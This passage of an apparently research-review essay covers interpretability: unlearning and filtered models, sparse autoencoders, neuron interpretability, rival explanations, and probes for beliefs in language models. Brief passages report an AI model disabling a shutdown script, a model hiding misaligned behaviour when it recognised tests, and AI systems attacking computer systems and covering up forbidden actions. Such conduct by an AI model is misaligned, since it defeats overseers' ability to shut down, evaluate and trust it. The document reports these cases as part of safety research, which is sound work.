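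O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the filtered models on text about biological threats. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The researchers report that several hundred steps of retraining, or fewer, can consistently undo existing safeguards added after training.

Unlike Deeb and Roger's retraining, this retraining uses text that could teach the models the material in question. A filtered model that improves may be learning it for the first time, so the relevant measure is how quickly each model improves. The LessWrong post *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* explains the difference in speed by saying that an unlearned model still has the structure behind an ability and training only has to reconnect it to the output, while a filtered model has to build that structure. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and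 colleagues, 2026) notes that simple retraining can even bring back erased concepts inadvertently.

Deeb and Roger objected that relearning speed is hard to interpret because nobody knows how fast a model without the knowledge would learn. Filtered models can supply that comparison. If an unlearned model needs 200 steps to reach a score that a matching filtered model reaches after 10,000, it almost certainly kept some of the knowledge. If both need 10,000, the unlearned model may have lost the knowledge, or its developers may have used a method designed to slow retraining.

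Filtered models also show how much a test can overstate knowledge. Some multiple-choice questions are easy to guess by elimination, so O'Brien and colleagues prepared one subset of WMDP's biology questions that are hard to answer with such shortcuts, and another that lists no options. A filtered model's score on the ordinary questions is a better baseline than the 25% expected from random guessing.

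Even a filtered model may still know some of what the filter was meant to remove. A document with only one of the listed terms passes the filter, and a model might infer some facts from general biology. The models could also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and none of the defences tested withstood a combination of retraining and information in the prompt. The experiment used small models, which the researchers trained only until the unfiltered one scored 50% on the biology questions. Larger models may be better at inferring the missing facts.

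### When a failed search counts

Finding nothing is evidence of absence only to the extent that the search would have found the knowledge if it were there. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the model still has the knowledge, and s the probability that the search finds it if so. If the search never raises false alarms, the probability that the model has the knowledge after a failed search is

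p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)].

| Probability before the search | s = 20% | s = 90% | s = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44% | 9% | 1% |
| 90% | 88% | 47% | 8% |

The second row seems closer to a typical unlearned model, given how often the tested methods have left knowledge hidden in the model. In that case, even when a search that detects hidden knowledge nine times out of ten finds nothing, the odds that the knowledge is still there are almost even. A probe on a model treated with RMU may have a low s, so we would learn little if it found nothing.

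Running several searches helps only if they fail for different reasons. In the second row, three independent searches with s = 90% would reduce the probability to under 1%. But if unlearning has scrambled the activations, a linear probe, a lens and an activation oracle could all fail together, and the second and third failures would add little evidence to the first. Retraining the model, altering the questions and restoring neurons make a more varied set of searches.

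Researchers can estimate s by running the search on models in which they have hidden the same knowledge. The model with frozen layers was one such test, but it covers only one way of hiding facts. A better set of tests would include models in which each fact is hidden separately, because Deeb and Roger expect their method to have trouble with those. It would also use facts from the main training instead of ones added at the end.

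The search also needs a comparison with a model that never had the knowledge, such as a twin trained on filtered data. The most convincing evidence for removal would be that no test could distinguish the unlearned model from this twin. The unlearned model would rank the right answers no higher than the twin does, gain no more from retraining on independent facts, learn the material no faster, and show no suppressed answer when researchers reset its neurons. An explanation of what unlearning had changed would strengthen this evidence, particularly if it accounted for the lost answers without a trigger or a block at the output.

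Such a twin would be very expensive for the largest models, because it means repeating the main training. A model with removable modules could be a cheaper substitute. The search ought to find the knowledge when the module is switched on and fail when it is off. But success with the module on would show only that the search can find knowledge stored in the module, and a developer should worry about knowledge that ended up outside it.

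## Technical limits that the cases share

A full account of how a network produces an answer would help settle whether unlearning removed the answer or only blocked it. Sharkey and colleagues describe the steps needed to build such an account: researchers have to divide the network into parts, propose what each part does and check the proposals. Each step has an unsolved problem. Researchers disagree about which parts to use, several accounts can fit the same network, and on many practical tasks an elaborate decomposition does no better than a simple method.

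### More concepts than dimensions

Many neurons, the obvious parts to study first, respond to unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in an image model, fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Barez and colleagues list superposition among the field's core hypotheses.

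Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the network has to represent three concepts. The network can place them 120° apart, with "cat" at (1, 0), "car" at (−0.5, 0.87) and "Rome" at (−0.5, −0.87). To read a concept, later layers multiply each number in the activation by the matching number in the concept's vector, add the products and treat negative results as zero.

| Concepts present | Activation | "Cat" reading | "Car" reading | "Rome" reading |
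|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| cat and car | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme works perfectly for one concept at a time, less well for two, and not at all for three, so it suits concepts that rarely occur together. It also makes each number hard to interpret on its own, because the first number changes with all three concepts.

Sparse autoencoders are meant to recover the original directions. In a common version, training looks for a dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, … of length 1, and for strengths a₁, a₂, … that are never negative, to minimise

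‖h − (a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …)‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + …).

The first term measures how badly the features rebuild the activation h. The second makes features costly to use, and λ sets the price.

### Features that depend on the dictionary

The features found depend partly on the size of the dictionary. If texts about cats give the activation (1, 0.2) and texts about dogs give (1, −0.2), a single "animal" feature along (1, 0) can rebuild each with a squared error of 0.04. A dictionary with room for one more feature can have separate features for cats and dogs and rebuild both activations exactly. Researchers call this feature splitting. The formula doesn't determine whether the model has one concept here or two.

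Barez and colleagues group splitting with absorption, but absorption is a more serious problem for anyone looking for knowledge in a model. Suppose the activation for "elephant" is the sum of an "animal" direction and a perpendicular direction for what is special about elephants, each of length 1. Using two features incurs a sparsity penalty of 2λ, while a single feature along the sum incurs only √2λ ≈ 1.41λ, so training favours the single feature. The "animal" feature then does not activate on elephants, and a researcher could easily conclude that the model had not represented an animal.

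Two training runs can also produce different dictionaries. One possible reason is that some structures, such as the circles on which language models place numbers, have no natural division into features. A dictionary could describe points on a clock face with features at 12, 3, 6 and 9 o'clock, or with features at the four points halfway between them. Both sets describe the circle equally well on average, so the random starting values could determine which one a run learns. If two runs learned different sets, a researcher who found a feature for "about 3 o'clock" in one would not find it in the other.

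Dictionaries also leave out part of the activation. Lucius Bushnaq, one of Sharkey's co-authors, estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) that when an autoencoder's output replaces the residual stream at one layer, the model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Papers often made the damage look small by comparing it with the effect of deleting the activation. If a model's loss is 2.0 normally, 2.4 with the autoencoder and 10 with the activation deleted, the autoencoder "recovers" 95% of the loss, but an increase of 0.4 can equal the gain from a great deal of training. Neel Nanda replied that converting loss into computation is hard to do well. Even if Bushnaq's estimate was too pessimistic, the missing part could contain whatever an auditor is looking for.

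### Are neurons good units after all?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had given up on neurons too soon. In 2019, he and Chris Olah had found a circuit that researchers came to cite as an example of superposition, in which an image model seemed to spread a "car" feature over unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now says they misread it, because no later neuron uses that combination. He also improved the image model's architecture and retrained it at the same size on the same data. In the last layer, almost none of the original model's neurons were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% of the new model's.

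Cammarata thinks that most neurons that look polysemantic started with one meaning and extended it. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He says the figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job. For example, the neuron that adds "John" in unrelated facts has one job if its job is described as supplying a name, but at least two if it is described as supplying facts. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts *at once* in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

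Goodfire followed this essay with a technical study of another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that its MLP layers contain many groups of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, ablated the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons and tested whether another model could use them:

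- Given a description, the model could tell passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy.
- When it simulated a neuron's strong activations token by token, the simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron.
- It could write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The last result is the most impressive because it required going beyond the examples on which a neuron was known to fire. Passages that make a neuron fire are much easier to tell from random text than from text on a closely related subject.

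The pruning figures came from a single model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights, measuring how many neurons each model has to keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. The table shows the results for the four families of dense models, which have no router.

| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
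|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons needed fell with model size in every family. In Gemma 3 it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed still rose about twentyfold because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest. Goodfire's model also looks less sparse when one counts the shared expert, which processes every token. Tigges and colleagues had left that expert untouched. When it is included, their rule keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons, or 12% if one ranks all the neurons together.

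Routers may also make neurons look more selective than they are, because an expert's neurons receive only the tokens the router sends them. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router made the neurons look almost as selective. The study does not yet include this check for Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

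These results are compatible. Tigges and colleagues show that many neurons have short, useful descriptions, while the reply shows that a complete account of a large model's response to even one token would involve a very large number of neurons. An account of one fact might need far fewer, since in Shone and Dunlap's tests a few hundred neurons or fewer were usually enough to make a model get a fact wrong. Even if neurons are readable, their outputs still overlap in the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 460,000 neurons write to a stream with 4,096 dimensions, so their output vectors cannot all be perpendicular to one another.

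The 2.9% rise in loss is also an average over ordinary text. A model could lose a rare fact completely with hardly any effect on this average, so the test does not show that weak activations contain no knowledge. In the LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire's results rest on and suggests repeating the tests on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. Neuron descriptions would be most valuable on such inputs, because reading the prompt gives little idea of what the model will do.

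### Several explanations for one network

Even when researchers agree on a network's parts, the evidence may not single out one explanation. Maxime Méloux and colleagues tested this in their 2025 paper *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. The networks computed simple logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Several circuits could reproduce the same network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. When the researchers started from candidate algorithms and looked for them in the network, more than one algorithm passed the causal tests.

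A network with four neurons shows how this can happen. It receives two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and computes

n₁ = max(0, a − b), n₂ = max(0, b − a), n₃ = max(0, a + b), n₄ = max(0, a + b − 1)

output = ½(n₁ + n₂) + ½(n₃ − 2n₄).

It answers "different" if the output is above 0.25.

| a, b | n₁ + n₂ | n₃ − 2n₄ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
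| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a researcher switches off n₃ and n₄, the output for unequal inputs falls to 0.5 and every answer is still correct. Switching off n₁ and n₂ instead has exactly the same effect. The network therefore contains two circuits, either of which is enough to explain every answer. One uses n₁ and n₂ to check whether either input is larger than the other, and the second uses n₃ and n₄ to count the ones and correct for a count of two. A researcher who found one of them could easily stop there. The circuits give different results on an unusual input, such as when a and b are both 0.5. In that case n₁ and n₂ contribute nothing, but n₃ − 2n₄ is 1, and the full network wrongly answers "different". A researcher could predict this mistake from the counting circuit but not from the other one.

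The problem is worse if researchers may translate activations into an algorithm's variables however they like. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted mapping can match any network to any algorithm. For example, a network with random weights might produce a different activation for each of the four inputs above. A mapping can list the activations for (0, 1) and (1, 0) as "true" and the other two as "false", in which case the mapping computes XOR rather than the network. Such a mapping can also pass intervention tests, because it can set the variable to "false" by substituting whichever activation makes the network give the output that the algorithm predicts.

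Sutter and colleagues also did this in practice, using language models with random weights and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". The models could not do the task, but the mappings scored perfectly on the intervention test.

The simplest remedy is to allow only linear mappings, which can't do much computation themselves. But this assumes that the model stores its variables linearly and that they match the labels the researchers have chosen. Linear probes for black and white discs failed on Othello-GPT even though the model represented the board. Researchers could instead allow complex mappings but penalise their complexity, though Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to weigh accuracy against complexity.

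Another remedy is to fit the mapping to one kind of evidence and test it on another. Li and colleagues trained probes to predict only the discs on the board from Othello-GPT's activations, then used the probes to edit those activations and checked which moves the model predicted. The tests included boards that no game could reach, where a mapping that only listed the right answers for known positions would have failed.

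Researchers can also run the same analysis on a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of random networks. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. Because they used a standard analysis that did not correct for the number of places tested, they found parts of the brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs. The same could happen with a dictionary of 100,000 features. If an unrelated feature has a one in 1,000 chance of passing a test for some concept, about 100 will pass by accident. Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, testing it against specific rival explanations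 and reporting its uncertainty.

Non-uniqueness is a greater problem for claims about *how* a model does something than for claims about *whether* it can. Both circuits in the four-neuron network compute XOR, so a researcher who picked the wrong one would still be right that the network can tell equal inputs from unequal ones. But even a claim about whether a model can do something is unsupported if the mapping, rather than the model, performed the computation.

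### When simpler methods do as well

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties if they judge a method by what it lets them do. Google DeepMind's interpretability team began recommending this after spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. For most of that time, they measured progress by how well the autoencoders reconstructed activations from a few features. They say in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that this taught them little, because nobody knew how small the reconstruction error had to be for the features to be useful.

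Google DeepMind's team learned more from practical tests, many of which went badly. The team had predicted that a probe built from a few interpretable features would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. Results on unlearning were also poor. The autoencoders did help researchers find things they had not thought to look for, such as the features in Gemma 2 that distinguish known names from unknown ones. Google DeepMind advises using them for discovery, and building a dataset once there is a definite question to answer.

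In several of these comparisons, the simpler method, such as an ordinary probe or a steering vector, also used the model's activations. The results are therefore evidence against using sparse autoencoders for these purposes, but not against looking inside the model. Similarly, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons they selected by meaning usually detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Selecting neurons this way requires no labels, so it is most useful where none are available.

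Sometimes black-box methods can explain a model's behavior without any need to examine its activations. When Google DeepMind researchers investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down, they began by reading its written reasoning. This suggested that it was confused, because it had been told both to finish a set of mathematics problems and to allow the shutdown. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

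White-box methods did better when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests had dropped to 0%, apparently because the model recognised the tests. When researchers subtracted a vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not improve on it. The obvious black-box alternative is to make the tests more realistic, but it is hard to make them realistic enough to fool a capable model. Google DeepMind points out that researchers still have to check that the bad behaviour comes from removing that awareness and is not a side effect of steering.

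### Practical safety work or full explanations

Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It was disappointed by progress, including its own, and had found that most existing techniques worked poorly on what it most wanted to understand, such as the behaviour of agents that reason at length and use tools. The team now starts from a safety problem, chooses a "proxy task" (a test on current models that shows whether a method is making progress on that problem), and tries the simplest methods first. It wants results within about ten years, and particularly values work that would be useful if very advanced AI arrives in two to five years. It still considers full reverse engineering reasonable to pursue as one of several approaches.

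Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later, partly for a different reason. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team now favours work likely to help within 6 to 18 months. He expects problems to become harder to catch by reading what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Claude and other AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. If Lindsey is right, the comparison between white-box and black-box methods will change as models improve. Reading Gemini's reasoning was enough to explain its resistance to shutdown, but might not be enough for a model that reasons without writing anything down.

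Some researchers think the field is giving up too early. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that interpretability has drawbacks that black-box methods don't, so judging both by the same scores favors methods that beat the baseline over methods that produce understanding. It gives natural language autoencoders as an example of a method that fails on both counts, because their descriptions can be false and nobody can trace which part of an activation led to them. One reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories, and would have achieved less if they had considered only work that would be useful within ten years. Another replied that most progress comes from small steps.

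Proxy tasks can also mislead. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". It would score perfectly on a test made up of such cases but miss a model that deceives more carefully. An explanation of how a model deceives might reveal this weakness before the detector fails, whereas another good score on the same test would not. Barez and colleagues list the fidelity of proxies among the field's open problems.

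The argument for full explanations is strongest for claims of absence. Accounting for everything a model does would help show that it has no hidden goal or dangerous knowledge, but no current dictionary or set of neurons comes close to doing that. Researchers may be able to support such claims with less work by testing a search on models with and without the knowledge. This test is itself a proxy task and doesn't require explaining the rest of the network.

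## Whether a network can believe or know a proposition

Even a dictionary that named every feature in a model would only list concepts. People usually explain each other's actions in terms of propositions. For example, someone takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. Philosophers call belief, desire and similar states propositional attitudes, because each is a stance towards a proposition. Chalmers calls the search for such states in AI systems *propositional interpretability*, and argues that finding concepts is not enough.

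If the concepts "model", "user" and "deceive" are all active, the model may be representing that it is deceiving the user, that the user is deceiving it, or that nobody is deceiving anybody. A researcher who knew that the proposition was "the model deceives the user" still wouldn't know whether the model believes this is happening, wants it to happen, thinks it 30% likely, or is supposing it for the sake of argument. A safety team would want to respond very differently to each.

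Chalmers proposes *thought logging* as a long-term goal. A thought-logging system would record a model's propositional attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, a judgement with credence 0.8 (a degree of belief, from 0 to 1) that moving the queen to f8 will win, and the new goal of making that move. No log could be complete, because anyone who believes that Paris is in France is presumably also disposed to accept that Paris is in France or pigs can fly, and likewise for any other claim added after the "or". Chalmers therefore suggests logging only active judgements, or searching for attitudes of a particular kind.

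The idea goes back to a problem from the 1970s called radical interpretation. Donald Davidson asked how someone who could observe only a stranger's behaviour could work out what the stranger believes, wants and means. In David Lewis's version, the interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to derive his beliefs, desires and meanings from them. Lewis did not think anyone would face this task, since nobody has that much information about a person. Researchers have nearly that much about a neural network, but they have no agreed rule for deriving beliefs and desires from its weights and activations.

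### Which concepts belong together

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (2024), Feng, Russell and Steinhardt tried to recover whole propositions from a 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2. They gave the model passages that stated the country, job and favourite food of two people, with sentences such as "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru." Linear probes identified the names, countries, jobs and foods. To determine who lived where, the researchers used an earlier finding that part of a token's activation marks which other tokens it belongs with.

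For example, if this part of the activations consisted of two numbers, it might be (1, 0) at "Alice", (0, 1) at "Bob" and (0.9, 0.1) at "Laos". Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 0.9 for Laos with Alice and 0.1 for Laos with Bob, so the method outputs that Alice lives in Laos. In the real model, 50 of the 5,120 dimensions were enough to carry this information. When the researchers swapped that part of the activations between two names, the model tended to swap its answers about where the two people lived, so it was using the information.

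The table compares the probes with asking the model directly. Each method's score is the number of propositions its list shares with the correct list, divided by the number that appear on either list. A method that lists five of the six correct propositions and one incorrect one scores 5/7, or 0.71.

| Text | Asking the model | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Short stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
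| Stories in Spanish | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Short stories, after "Always answer the opposite" | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Stories in Spanish, model trained to answer these wrongly | 0.00 | 0.68 |

So the probes often recovered what the passage said even when the model's answers were wrong, though in the last row they got all six propositions right only 9% of the time. In another test, on gender stereotypes about jobs, the probes were biased too, but less than the answers. Feng and colleagues infer that the bias affects both how the model links people to their attributes and how it answers questions about them.

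These probes identify propositions without showing that the model believes them. They would presumably identify much the same propositions if the passage were labelled as fiction. They also work only for a fixed set of names and attributes, and in a passage about three people they did not clearly separate the second from the third. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) reports another subspace that carries such relations and keeps its structure when the text is shuffled.

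The Jacobian lens may miss these links. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested it in *A Bag of Concepts?* on sentences in which, for example, a doctor treats a nurse or a nurse treats a doctor. In three open models, a linear probe on the full residual stream at the end of the sentence identified who did what to whom with at least 97.5% accuracy. A probe on only the part of the stream that the lens picks out was 57–59% accurate, slightly worse than one on a random part of the same size. A monitor based on the lens might therefore show "user", "model" and "deceive" without showing who was deceiving whom.

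The high score on the full stream is less impressive than it looks, because the probe did worse than chance when the researchers trained it on some pairs, such as doctor and nurse, and tested it at the end of sentences about a new pair. The lens also sometimes captures information about roles. In one of the three models, removing the lens's ten most active directions at the word for the person in question cut accuracy on questions about roles from 99% to 74% and affected a comparison task much less.

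### What the model accepts and what James believes

A model also has to distinguish what it takes to be true from the beliefs it attributes to other people. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on this, which a system of AI agents designed and ran. In one example prompt, James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is in New Jersey. The model then has to give either the final's actual location or the location James believes.

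In Pythia 1B, a small open model, the agents found separate attention heads that mattered for the two questions:

| Heads switched off | Accuracy on the fact | Accuracy on the other person's belief |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| One head in layer 4 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Heads in layers 7, 9 and 12 | 0.21 | 1.00 |

Neither ablation made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text, and switching off random heads had little effect. The ability to report another person's belief also appeared earlier in training than the ability to stick to the fact. Using a probe to identify the type of question and then amplifying the matching heads raised accuracy by 15.3 percentage points in the smallest Pythia model tested and by 3.5 in the largest.

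This is good evidence that the two kinds of answer depend on different parts of the network, but those parts may not represent beliefs. The head in layer 4 could just copy the place named in the prompt, and the later heads could favour an answer recalled from the weights. Switching off the later heads would then make the model answer "Los Angeles" to both questions, which fits the bottom row. A prompt that mentioned Los Angeles but not anyone's belief about it would help distinguish these explanations.

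Researchers have less evidence about the difference between believing and wanting. Chalmers notes that probes suit belief-like states, because researchers can label statements as true or false, and that it is not obvious how to extend probes to goals.

### What makes an activation about something

All these experiments assume that activations can be about things, such as Laos or James. Williams and colleagues point out that researchers use "feature" both for a direction inside the network and for what that direction represents. Philosophers call the direction the *vehicle* and what it represents the *content*. A theory of content explains why a vehicle represents the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, rather than bridges in general or the words "Golden Gate".

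One answer is that a state represents what it carries information about. Smoke carries information about fire because the two go together, and a direction could represent the bridge because it is active when the bridge comes up. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that, on theories like this, language models face no special obstacle to representing the world, and that the theories explain why probes are relevant. But on the philosopher Fred Dretske's strict definition, a state carries the information that it is raining only if it is raining. If representing were the same as carrying information in this sense, no representation could be wrong, so these theories need a looser notion of information or an extra condition.

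Other theories are based on *use*, meaning what a state makes the system do. For example, when researchers amplified one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model kept talking about the Golden Gate Bridge. Chalmers observes that causal tracing relies almost entirely on use, while probing relies on information unless researchers follow it with an intervention. He adds that many philosophers now combine the two, because theories based on information work well for perception but less well for concepts such as democracy, and theories based on use often leave several contents possible.

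A third kind of theory appeals to *function*. If evolution kept a frog's visual mechanism because it helped frogs catch flies, then the mechanism represents flies, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake. In a network, training takes the place of evolution. Language models are first trained to predict text, so a state that helped because it tracked what people write about cities might represent what people say about them rather than where they are.

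The last candidate is *structural resemblance*. A street map represents Manhattan partly because its lines relate to one another the way the streets do. Othello-GPT's internal board and the circles on which models place numbers could represent in this way. The system also has to use the resemblance, since the cracks in a wall might happen to match some town's street plan without representing it.

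In 2023, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding turned some of these ideas into three criteria that researchers can test. For a model's activations to represent a property, they must carry information about it, the model must use that information for its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. Othello-GPT does well on all three. Probes can read its internal board, editing that board changes the moves it predicts, and an edited board misrepresents the real one.

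Harding's criteria apply relative to a task, so the conclusion here would be that the model represents the board *for predicting legal moves*. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to a task makes such claims less general and therefore less explanatory. It also drops the third criterion, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own.

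### Four criteria for belief

Representing a proposition is different from believing it. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four criteria for a belief-like representation, each a matter of degree. The table applies them to Marks and Tegmark's truth probe.

| Criterion | What it requires | Marks and Tegmark's probe |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readings are mostly right where the model should know the answer | Met for simple statements |
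| Coherence | The readings fit together across rewordings, negations and combinations such as "A and B" | Partly met, because the direction can change when a statement contains "not" |
| Uniformity | One method of reading works across subjects | Doubtful, because the direction can differ even between closely related kinds of statement |
| Use | The model relies on the representation in the way it would rely on a belief | Met for judging statements true or false, but not shown for most other tasks |

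Herrmann and Levinstein ask for accuracy because true beliefs should help explain why models perform so well. They considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the training data, since developers could train a model on falsehoods, but reasonableness is much harder to test than accuracy. A researcher can validate a method for identifying beliefs on questions where the model ought to be right, then use it to look for false beliefs elsewhere.

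The failures of earlier truth probes showed that accuracy and coherence aren't enough to identify a belief. Uniformity, which means representing truth the same way across subjects, would help a probe work on questions nobody has labelled, but Herrmann and Levinstein describe it as a pragmatic requirement. A model might keep track of truth differently for each subject, so a lack of uniformity is weaker evidence against belief than a failure to use the representation at all.

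Use is the hardest criterion to test. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model choosing between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. If researchers shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and it then chooses the newspaper, it was probably using the representation as a belief. Marks and Tegmark's intervention changed only whether the model classified a statement as true. Later steering experiments found that a general truth direction had little effect on answers to factual questions. A test based on correct answers would also be inadequate, because a model needs true beliefs to deceive someone as much as it does to answer honestly.

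The criteria concern beliefs at one moment, and Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs must also be stable over time. The truth directions that reversed during long conversations would not meet that requirement.

### Five positions on machine belief

Philosophers disagree about what a belief is, and this affects what a successful probe is evidence for. For example, when asked who makes the Volvo B58 bus, Gemma 2 9B would most likely name BMW, although a probe on its activations scored "Volvo Buses" highest.

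Some philosophers hold that believing something means having an internal representation that plays the right role. On this view, interpretability can find beliefs directly. If the activations that favour Volvo also guided the model's other answers about the bus, then the model would believe that Volvo makes it but fail to say so. Nobody has tested whether they do, so the probe result doesn't settle whether the model has this belief. Herrmann and Levinstein look for such representations, though they accept that other accounts of belief don't require them.

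Others identify belief with a *pattern of dispositions*. Someone who believes that Volvo makes the bus will tend to say so, send repair questions to Volvo and be surprised to hear otherwise. Gemma's pattern is mixed, since it tends to say BMW but rates "Volvo Buses" as almost certainly correct when asked about that answer. A dispositionalist can say that the model partly believes that Volvo makes the bus. On this view, internal evidence matters because it helps predict how the model would behave in untested situations. Once all the model's dispositions are known, a probe can discover nothing more about what it believes.

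On a third view, a system's beliefs are the ones included in the *best interpretation* of it. Davidson held that an interpreter must assume that most of a person's beliefs are true and consistent, or the person's words would make no sense. If only behaviour counts, as it did for Davidson, two networks that behave alike in every situation have the same beliefs, however different they are inside. Lewis's interpreter may also use facts about a system's internals, so evidence from probes could count.

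Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone can reveal a language model's beliefs. An experimenter can offer a person a choice between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true, to see which they think is more likely. The experimenter can also ask for a probability x and pay 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the proposition is true and 1 − x² if it is false. Someone who thinks rain is 70% likely expects to earn the most by saying 0.7. A model cannot collect the money and may not care about it. They also argued in 2024 that models do little besides output probabilities for words, but this argument is weaker now that models work as agents on long tasks, which gives an interpreter far more behaviour to explain.

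Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, objects to saying that a language model on its own has beliefs. In a 2022 paper he wrote that such a model "doesn't 'really' know anything" because fundamentally it only predicts sequences. He argues that when people ask a model who first walked on the Moon, they are really asking which words are likely to follow the question in human text. He was writing about the "bare-bones" model, not a larger system that can look things up or act in the world.

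Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and as a by-product humans keep track of truth in many areas. A model might likewise represent where cities are because that helps it predict text. The reply shows that predicting words does not rule out having beliefs. Othello-GPT is a clear case of a network that learned to track a board because it had to predict moves. But the reply does not show that any model has beliefs, which Herrmann and Levinstein treat as an open empirical question. It also doesn't address the view that belief requires a system to check its claims against the world, because a probe could not establish whether a system does this.

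Chalmers avoids part of the dispute by defining *generalized propositional attitudes*, which do not require a mind. In his sense, even a thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have the goal that it be 70. Researchers can then study a model's goals and how it represents the world without first deciding whether it is conscious or understands anything. Because a thermostat has such attitudes, showing that a model has *some* of them means very little, and the interesting question is which ones it has. Chalmers still thinks it is worth asking whether AI systems have beliefs in the full sense, but he suspects that "belief" has several meanings and that some of the disagreement is about words.

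Attitudes may help explain what a model does, even if its algorithm already explains all of it. Chalmers accepts that an algorithmic explanation may predict better. But people may be unable to follow such an explanation, and it can miss what different cases have in common. For example, two chess programs with very different code might both move the queen because they are trying to win.

### What knowledge adds to belief

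Nobody can know something false. If Lionel Messi leaves Inter Miami, a model that stored the fact that he plays there will no longer know where he plays, even though its weights haven't changed. So even with a perfect method for reading a model's beliefs, researchers would need to check separately whether those beliefs are true before calling them knowledge.

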